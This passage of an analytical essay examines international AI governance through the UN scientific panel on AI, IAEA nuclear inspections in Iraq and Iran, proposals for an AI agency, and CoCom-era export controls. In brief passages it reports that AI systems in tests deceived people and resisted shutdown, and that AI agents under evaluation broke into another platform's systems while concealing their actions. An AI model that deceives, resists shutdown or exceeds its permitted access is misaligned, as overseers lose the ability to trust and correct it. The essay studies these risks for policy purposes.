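Uruguay's representative spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc. She regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter, and repeated the bloc's demand that developing countries have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China separately urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In UN usage, capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use AI.

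Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which he called a potential conflict of interest. This is the same type of objection as the one to members from Google or Microsoft, since in each case an employer has a stake in what the panel finds. The resolution deals with both only through disclosure.

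The panel had not yet met, so none of this can have distorted its findings. The United States objected to the UN assessing AI at all, while Ukraine objected to who would do it. The vote showed how much the decision rule matters. If the Assembly had needed consensus, as the IPCC does, the United States could have kept the panel from starting work, but under majority voting it could only register its dissent. The United States loses little by dissenting, since the panel publishes its reports and American officials can read them whether or not they approve of who wrote them.

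The resolution left open how the members would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion. The British delegate urged them to agree on a procedure and publish it.

### A report without recommendations

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN, 2026). Ressa told journalists that the members had written the preliminary report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. According to the UN's transcript of the press conference, she summarised it in three messages: AI is not slowing down, power over it is concentrating in a few companies and countries, and nobody can guarantee that the most advanced systems will follow instructions. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. In laboratory tests, AI systems have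 deceived people and resisted being shut down.

An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The subject was in the news because the US government had just let Anthropic restore two models it had ordered the company to disable. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and that doing so would make its work "very politicized" and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila alike.

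The co-chairs were defending a rule that governments had imposed on them in the resolution, which asks for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The rule gives governments less to fight over, but it does not remove politics from the report because the authors must still choose which facts to put first, as the IPCC's experience with income groups showed. It also cannot stop others from drawing conclusions on the panel's behalf. When Guterres introduced the report, he told governments not to wait and warned that they would lose influence if AI advanced without shared rules.

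Ressa's description of the drafting suggests a second way the panel might soften its own findings. She said that forty scientists from different backgrounds "build toward the center" rather than drift toward the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum they all agreed on. Bargaining among experts can weaken a conclusion much as bargaining among delegates can, but it is politicisation only if the members are protecting their countries. Ressa said differences between nations had not been the hardest part. She is hardly a neutral witness, but nobody has published evidence that contradicts her.

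### Can outsiders check the panel's independence?

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that readers had no way to judge its independence from either industry or states (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended the panel.

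Tucker and colleagues began with money and personal interests. The report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But it gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations by individual members. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture, and compared the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. By comparison, the lack of published declarations is less worrying than the lack of any known committee with the power to make a member stand aside. The resolution does not oblige the UN to publish what members disclose, but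 it does call for donors' contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names alone provides little of that.

They also complained that the report hides disagreement. It presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". That is hard to reconcile with Ressa's account of a minimum that all had agreed on, and a reader cannot tell which points members disputed or how many dissented. Tucker and colleagues observed that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and covers the everyday harms of existing systems more briefly. They did not doubt anyone's integrity, but wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics.

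The panel's evidence has a similar weakness. The panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its statements about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from those developers and people close to them. The resolution limits the panel to existing research and gives it no power to demand data. A company can therefore affect the panel's conclusions by publishing favourable results and withholding others, without contacting any of its members.

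Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports as they filter the IPCC's summaries. The UN has a fairly good answer to this concern. Its *FAQ* states that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the resolution gives member states a right to comment but not to change the text. The report's content also suggests that states did not control it. China had asked for capacity-building to be a core issue, and the United States had wanted no panel at all, but the panel put the dangers of frontier AI first and drew attention to America's share of the world's computing power.

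This is still indirect evidence. Tucker and colleagues asked the UN panel to publish records of its work, including meeting summaries and its responses to outside experts. Until it does, nobody can measure governments' influence on it as Crippa and Bayer did at the IPCC. A panel that works in private with scientists is better protected from governments than one that negotiates its text with governments, but it has more difficulty proving that it has resisted pressure.

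Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's opening definitions are political. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives". The panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or the people who set them. Salvaggio thinks this wording steers policymakers away from holding developers responsible, and traces it partly to Bengio's concern with systems that act in ways their designers did not expect. The criticism of the definition is fair, but Salvaggio also quotes a later passage of the report that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so the panel did not leave developers out altogether. No government is known to have asked for the wording, which seems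 to reflect the experts' outlook more than a state's interest.

### The September brief and the panel's donors

The panel's independence faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The panel examined the incident in its first thematic brief, released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusions. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it to. Bengio said that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The immediate lesson was that basic security practices had been overlooked. The panel's deeper concern was that current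 training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a large-scale loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

The panel, which the American government opposes, published a thematic brief that gives an unfavourable account of a leading American company. This is the best evidence so far that neither states nor companies dictate what the members write. They also produced the brief much faster than the IPCC could have, but the speed had drawbacks. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel issued this one as an "advance unedited version".

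Four days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Its general defence is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, but this does not address donors to the panel as a whole. The ties are a fault in how governments chose to fund the panel. They do not establish that anyone altered a finding, and the brief on OpenAI makes it less likely that donors demand favourable treatment for companies they have backed. Salvaggio would probably not be persuaded, since he regards warnings about extremely powerful AI as free advertising for the firms that sell it. On his view, a panel could alarm the public and still serve the industry.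 If he is right, a report's tone is weak evidence of a panel's independence, and the disclosures that Tucker and colleagues asked for matter more.

### Geneva and the Security Council

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society came to discuss how to regulate AI, which is changing faster than the rules for it (UN News, 2026). Governments ranked capacity-building as their first priority, while most other groups ranked safety first.

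The difference follows from what each participant stands to gain. Most governments have no company that trains frontier models, so a safety rule for such models would require nothing of them and they could not enforce it. Computing centres and training programmes, however, would bring them visible benefits at home. Researchers and campaigners do not stand to gain such programmes. Governments are entitled to rank these subjects as they like in a forum meant for political argument, and their ranking did not change the panel's evidence. But it suggests that a warning from scientists may not be enough to move safety to the top of the agenda, because the most powerful members of the panel's audience were mainly interested in something else, even if they agreed with its report.

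The dialogue was never likely to produce commitments. Its chairs write a summary, and the UN describes the dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. Governments that want to treat AI as a security threat need another forum. The Security Council met on the subject on 23 September, two days after the panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. The Council can adopt binding decisions, which the General Assembly generally cannot. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto as permanent members, so the Council can't bind either of them against its will.

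### The Russian resolution of November 2026

By the autumn the consensus of 2025 had publicly broken down. Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI governance in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all member states. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The committee approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to UN press release figures cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

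The text was mild. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on the civilian use of AI for development, addressed support for the panel and the dialogue, and called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The Russian news agency RAPSI, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), presented it simply as a resolution in support of the two bodies. Yet several governments that had welcomed the panel's creation objected.

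Their reasons were mostly procedural. Ireland, for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before real discussion of it had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected to the substance, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it.

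Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the supporters wanted to build their digital future without certain countries and corporations dictating to them, and accused Western states of trying to obstruct the text. Cuba's argument was closer to that of the Group of 77: it asked for developing countries to have a meaningful role in making AI and the rules for it. Mexico voted in favour but called on states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue.

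Of the events in the panel's first year, this vote comes closest to politicisation in the everyday sense, because states lined up partly according to who had proposed the text. But the dispute was about who should direct the UN's work on AI, and no delegate is reported to have asked the panel to change a finding. The same is true of the American objection in February and the competing priorities in Geneva. The conflicts of interest are more serious because they involve the people who write the findings and those who pay for the work. The UN has admitted that this creates a risk of distortion, but has not yet shown it can manage that risk.

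The full General Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December. A more important decision comes in 2027, when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact and may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue on their present terms. The panel is due to publish its first comprehensive report the same year. Its members will write the report knowing that governments cannot delete any of its text but could shorten the panel's life, rewrite its mandate or revive the plenary they dropped in June 2025.

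## Nuclear inspection: the IAEA in Iraq and Iran

The UN's AI panel has to rely on evidence that others choose to publish, whereas the IAEA can collect its own. Its inspectors enter nuclear plants, measure the material there and check it against what the state has declared. The inspectors determine whether there is a discrepancy, and governments decide what to do about it. In Iraq in 2003 and in Iran since, the worst failures came after the inspectors had reported.

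### From a declaration to the Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material and the places where it keeps or uses it, and updates these accounts as the material moves. Inspectors then check the accounts by counting and weighing fuel, examining the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits, and wiping surfaces for traces of undeclared uranium. Small amounts matter because the agency estimates that 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, could be enough for a bomb.

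A basic safeguards agreement gives inspectors routine access only to declared sites. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared facilities and found nothing wrong. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary second agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites.

The inspectors report to the Director General, who heads the secretariat and reports to the Board of Governors. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, 13 of the board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the conference of all members elects the other 22 for two years, with some balance between regions. The board decides most questions by simple majority, and no state has a veto. Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the IAEA's statute requires the board to notify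 the Security Council if it finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can block a decision.

Governments have little influence over the inspectors' report. Delegates cannot delete lines from it, as they can from an IPCC summary. The laboratories that analyse the wipe samples receive them identified only by code numbers. But a state can refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced.

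Members also supply intelligence on where to look, because inspectors cannot search a whole country. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of secret work in Iraq in 1991, and later in Iran, depended partly on intelligence agencies and informants. Governments choose which tips to pass on, and a tip can be mistaken or forged. Governments can also use inspections to spy, as the United States did in the 1990s when it used a separate UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

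Governments can also apply pressure by withholding money. In 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the IAEA's general conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and suspended its participation and payments until the following year. Politics has the most effect at the IAEA's board, where governments vote.

### Help with nuclear power in return for inspection

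States accept this much intrusion partly because they receive benefits in return. The IAEA's founders set it up in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to keep its help from serving military ends. It helps its members, which numbered 178 by 2024, with reactors, radiotherapy and other civilian uses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises a similar bargain in the NPT: states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in exchange the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful technology with states that comply with safeguards.

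This bargain addresses both reasons a state might refuse to join. Inspection reassures a state that would comply if it were sure its neighbours would too, and access to technology rewards one that would otherwise prefer to stay out. But sharing the technology also creates a danger, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb.

The treaty's terms are also unequal. The five permanent members of the Security Council have the nuclear weapons that the treaty forbids to others, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that states without them have consistently objected. These five members can use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies. A state can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

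### Iraq, 2002–03

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after a four-year absence, under a unanimous Security Council resolution. The IAEA handled nuclear inspections, while a separate UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Both answered to the Council, so the IAEA's board played little part. By 7 March 2003, when Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported to the Council, his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites.

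| | What the US government claimed | What the IAEA reported in March 2003 | What investigators concluded in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Iraq wanted them for centrifuges | No evidence of any purpose except making rockets | Rockets were the best explanation |
| Uranium from Africa | Iraq had tried to buy it, according to British intelligence | Documents describing a sale by Niger were not authentic | No evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991 |
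| The weapons programme | Iraq had restarted it | No evidence or plausible sign of a revival | Iraq had ended it in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |

The last column gives the conclusions of the Iraq Survey Group, which the US government and its allies set up after the invasion to find the weapons. The group had strong reason to report a nuclear programme if there was one. A British inquiry in 2004 defended the wider claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, citing other intelligence, but no inquiry found that Iraq had revived its programme.

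Blix was less definite than ElBaradei. His inspectors had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but Iraq could not account for some of the weapons it had once made, and he told the Council that he needed months more. The Iraq Survey Group later found only some old chemical munitions.

On 16 March Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had a record of missing what Iraq was doing. He was right about the years before 1991, when inspectors visited only the sites Iraq declared. In 2003 they could go anywhere and had specific allegations to test. The IAEA showed that the Niger documents were forged simply by comparing them with genuine correspondence. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March.

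The IAEA's finding was therefore correct, and political pressure had not changed it. It did not affect the outcome because two permanent members of the Security Council preferred their own intelligence, and the Council could not act against either of them. The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but dropped its opposition in 2005 when other governments would not join it.

### Iran and the votes of 2005 and 2006

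The dispute over Iran has lasted much longer, and the board has played a central role in it. In four votes, the board either found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement or reported Iran to the Security Council.

| Vote | What the inspectors had reported | What the board decided | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran had hidden nuclear work for years | Iran was in non-compliance, but the report to the Council could wait | 22, 1, 12 |
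| February 2006 | Important questions remained open | To report Iran to the Council | 27, 3, 5 |
| June 2025 | Iran had not declared material and activities at three places | Iran was in non-compliance, but the report could wait | 19, 3, 11 |
| September 2026 | Without access to bombed sites, they could not verify the material there | To report Iran to the Council | 23, 3, 8 |

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities. ElBaradei reported the following year that Iran had hidden a variety of nuclear work, but the board took more than two years to call this non-compliance. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, which agreed in November 2004 to suspend uranium enrichment and related work. The board acted only after Iran resumed part of that work in August 2005.

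Even then it did not notify the Security Council. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) explains that the United States had twice agreed to wait to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy. That aim was reasonable, but it was a political reason for postponing a step that the statute requires.

Governments also bargained over the February 2006 vote. Russia and China had abstained in September. According to Kerr, they agreed to vote in favour after the Western powers accepted that the Council should not act until after the board's March meeting. India also voted in favour, after the American ambassador in Delhi warned publicly in late January that a planned nuclear agreement between the two countries would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. These bargains affected the timing and size of the majority, but not the inspectors' evidence.

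The day after the vote, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. At its request, the agency removed seals and cameras that the basic agreement did not require. The board had tried to strengthen the inspectors' position, but the inspectors ended up seeing less than before.

The Security Council imposed sanctions over the following years, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left this deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to it. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran continued to comply at first, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions grew heavier. A state needs some confidence that inspectors' approval will bring the promised reward, and after 2018 Iran had little reason for such confidence.

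### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), reports the Director General's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, which had belonged to an organised programme that ended in the early 2000s. The agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept hidden, so it could not give an assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

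This conclusion was narrower than a finding that Iran was building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the Director General since 2019, said a few days later that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Nineteen states voted for the resolution. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and two members did not vote, according to the Saudi Gazette. UN Geneva (2025) reported the resolution along with rumours of an impending Israeli attack.

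Israel attacked Iran the next day, claiming that Iran had taken steps towards a weapon, and the United States joined the attack later that month. The board had supported talks between Iran and the United States and put off the report to the Security Council. It had not called for force. The resolution may have given the attackers a useful argument, but it can hardly have caused an operation of that size within a day.

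Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, though it later let inspectors into some undamaged sites. Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspecting the bombed sites, but *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled the agreement after the agency's board passed another critical resolution that November. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the warring sides signed a memorandum on ending it, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but inspectors still did not get into the bombed sites.

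The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding it in breach. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) adds that one member did not vote because it was behind with its contributions. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and argued that the war made safe access impossible. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

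The charge has some merit against the vote, since the United States had bombed the sites and then sponsored a resolution about Iran's failure to open them. It has much less merit against the inspectors, who reported that they had not seen the sites. Iran does not deny this. Iran's claim that access is impossible is also doubtful. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, so Iran seems to be withholding access at least partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

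The deadlock continued in late November 2026. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Nobody outside Iran could account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. A senior member of parliament called the request to inspect the bombed sites "entirely unreasonable", and other members were debating whether to leave the NPT (Press TV, 2026, *Tehran rejects IAEA’s ‘entirely unreasonable’ inspection of bombed nuclear sites*). The Security Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any new measure.

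### Chemical weapons in Syria

Governments modelled the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) on the IAEA, but its members later gave its staff a more politically exposed task. The OPCW could originally investigate whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who. A joint investigation with the UN named culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible itself. Russia could not block the decision because no state has a veto in the OPCW.

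Russia argued that the chemical weapons treaty gave the OPCW no such power and that Western states were turning it into a political instrument. The new team's first report, in 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. To support its charge of bias, Russia cited two former OPCW inspectors who disputed the organisation's findings on an attack at Douma in 2018. An inquiry for the OPCW concluded that the two had seen only part of the evidence. That inquiry was not independent enough to convince a sceptic, but in 2023 the team published a detailed case that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine.

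The 2018 vote was political, and Syria's allies lost it, but it did not dictate whom investigators should blame. It gave the OPCW the power to investigate who was responsible for an attack, which is the most important question about one. It also made the OPCW's staff a target for any government they named.

### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in 2023 a body like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems, and the UN Secretary-General also took up the idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives a detailed version. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI, just as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy and polices it. Governments would require developers to report any training run above a set amount of computing. At first, the agency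 would only compare what companies publish with what they have promised. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, and eventually it might send in auditors.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress how different the two technologies are. A common objection is that inspectors can weigh uranium, but an AI model is software that can be copied by anyone who obtains it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that unless an AI agency solves this problem, it would have the IAEA's form without the knowledge on which the IAEA's work is based.

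Belfield proposes monitoring the training process instead of the finished model. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. He estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

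Auditors could check for secret training by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Mauricio Baker, in a work Hatz reviewed, argues that with enough preparation such checks could make the problem no harder than ones nuclear inspectors have already solved.

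This is a good answer for the largest training runs, but it may not remain one. Chips emit no radiation, so they are easier to hide than uranium, and monitoring them does nothing about a model already stolen or released. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, and many more organisations could train one unnoticed. Belfield concedes that the case for his agency would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. Somebody also has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, because counting chips cannot show that.

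Critics also point out that governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. This difference matters less than it seems, because private firms operate many nuclear power stations and their governments are accountable to the IAEA for them. Belfield also expects that frontier AI would require oversight of only five to ten large companies.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because inspectors who test a model thoroughly may need access to the company's most valuable property. Wasil and colleagues note that protecting commercial secrets was one reason the United States rejected a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons. The American eavesdropping in Iraq gives governments another reason to worry about who inspectors might be working for. The cryptographic checks would help, since they reveal only whether a chip is in use, not what it is computing. Tests of the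 model itself would reveal far more, and Belfield recommends first trying out ways to protect secrets in pilot projects.

Belfield, replying to critics who call the IAEA a failure, says that most assessments find it successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. The Iraq and Iran cases largely support his claim about detection, at least since 1991, but they also show that a correct finding may change nothing if powerful states ignore it or protect the offender.

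That weakness would matter more for AI. The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, which lead in the technology and have vetoes in the Security Council. A promise to share the benefits of AI would not attract them much, since they already have the technology. Belfield also proposes denying advanced chips to states without certified rules, but that would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, though they think both sides might want it for their own safety.

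The treaties that reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals are a closer precedent for inspection between such powers. Under the START treaties, each side sent inspectors to the other's bases, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. Neither country had to trust an international board, and each could stop admitting inspectors if the other stopped. The arrangement worked for most of three decades. But Russia halted the inspections in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and the last treaty expired in February 2026.

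## Export controls: suppliers who must all agree

Export controls try to stop a state from acquiring a technology, whereas inspections check what it does with technology it already has. Supplier countries can require their companies to apply for a licence to export the technology, and refuse the licence when they distrust the buyer. Most of the disputed goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military purposes. For example, a machine that shapes propellers can make them for tankers or submarines.

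If one country blocks a sale and a foreign competitor makes it instead, the buyer still gets the goods and the country that refused loses the trade. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) gives these two dangers as the US Congress's reasons for wanting allies to coordinate. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how an American machine-tool maker, the Cyril Bath Company, ran into both in 1976. The company applied to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and the US government refused because they might help the Soviet aircraft industry. The government changed its mind when it learned that the Soviets could buy such presses from France, and asked its allies to approve the sale. The allies refused because France had never admitted to supplying any, although French exporters had already sold the presses without asking anyone.

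Suppliers face a coordination problem when they decide which goods to control. They may all want a common list, but each would prefer it to consist of goods that the others sell. Keeping to the list is an incentive problem, like the prisoners' dilemma. The temptation to cheat grows as compliance improves, because a supplier that sells while the rest hold back has the market to itself.

### CoCom, 1949–94

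The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and other communist states. A statement held by the Reagan Library (1987) describes its purpose as protecting the West's "qualitative technology edge" in weapons. The committee met in Paris, had no founding treaty and kept its lists of controlled goods secret. The lists covered nuclear goods, munitions and dual-use industrial goods. A member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items had to ask for an exception, and any other member could block it.

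The United States usually wanted longer control lists than Western Europe and Japan did, and it had less trade to lose. According to Wrubel, trade with the East made up 1.7% of American exports, but 2 to 6% of the trade of the larger European countries. When the Americans could not persuade their allies, they often controlled goods alone. By the late 1980s, their own list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that export controls cost the United States 188,000 jobs and $9 billion in output a year without much improving its security. These estimates cover all American controls, so the share due to the allies' reluctance is unknown.

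CoCom could do little about cheating. It had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no power to penalise a member. Each government policed its own exporters. Wrubel writes that the United States overlooked its allies' evasions until 1987 because it feared that pressure would break up the committee.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Around 1980, a spy ring in the US Navy warned the Soviet Union that the Americans could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. A Soviet trade organisation looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers. It found Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company in which the electronics group Toshiba held just over half the shares, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state.

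King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how two companies evaded CoCom's controls on exports to the Soviet Union. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply the Soviets with four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each weighed 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across by moving along nine axes at once. CoCom's rules prohibited exports of machines with three axes or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two and were for an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and told the Norwegian authorities a matching story. The Soviets installed the machines in a Leningrad shipyard. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold them four more, with five axes each, for $10.7 million, and passed these off as drilling machines.

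CoCom did not detect any of this. By one account, an employee of the trading firm that had arranged the deal tried to blackmail the companies, then wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sale from other clues. The public learned of it in April 1987.

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which shows how uncertain they were. Soviet designers had also made advances of their own. But even the lowest estimate is more than thirty times what Toshiba Machine received for all eight machines, and the navies of the whole alliance bore the cost.

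Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company over $100 million in sales. Japan also raised the maximum prison term for such offences from three years to five. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. A US presidential order banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company for three years, and stopped the federal government from buying from them or their parent companies.

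All these penalties came from national governments, and they fell on the firms that had become notorious. Toshiba's offence was fairly ordinary. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Most of CoCom's members preferred not to find out how common such sales were. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, every government involved except West Germany's ignored Norway's requests for help with the investigation.

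### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. In late 1993 its members accepted an American proposal to close it, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, and from 1994 each applied the old controls at its own discretion. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that the 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and that the parties reached agreement two years later. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took effect in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia.

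| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 Western and allied states by 1993 | 42 states, including Russia, India and Turkey |
| Aim | To deny strategic goods to communist states | To prevent build-ups of arms and dual-use goods that could destabilise any region |
| Adding an item to the list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Exporting a listed item | Other members could veto the more sensitive sales | Each government decides for itself |

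The last row shows the largest loss of control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Wassenaar has no rule against undercutting, so one member may approve a sale that another has refused. Members tell each other about some of their exports and refusals, but there are no inspections.

In return, the Wassenaar lists reach much further. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar lists without being members, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A non-aligned country can also accept a list that applies to every destination more easily than one that names enemies. But the members kept CoCom's unanimity rule while admitting Russia, even though CoCom had been created to contain the Soviet Union.

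### Russia's veto since 2022

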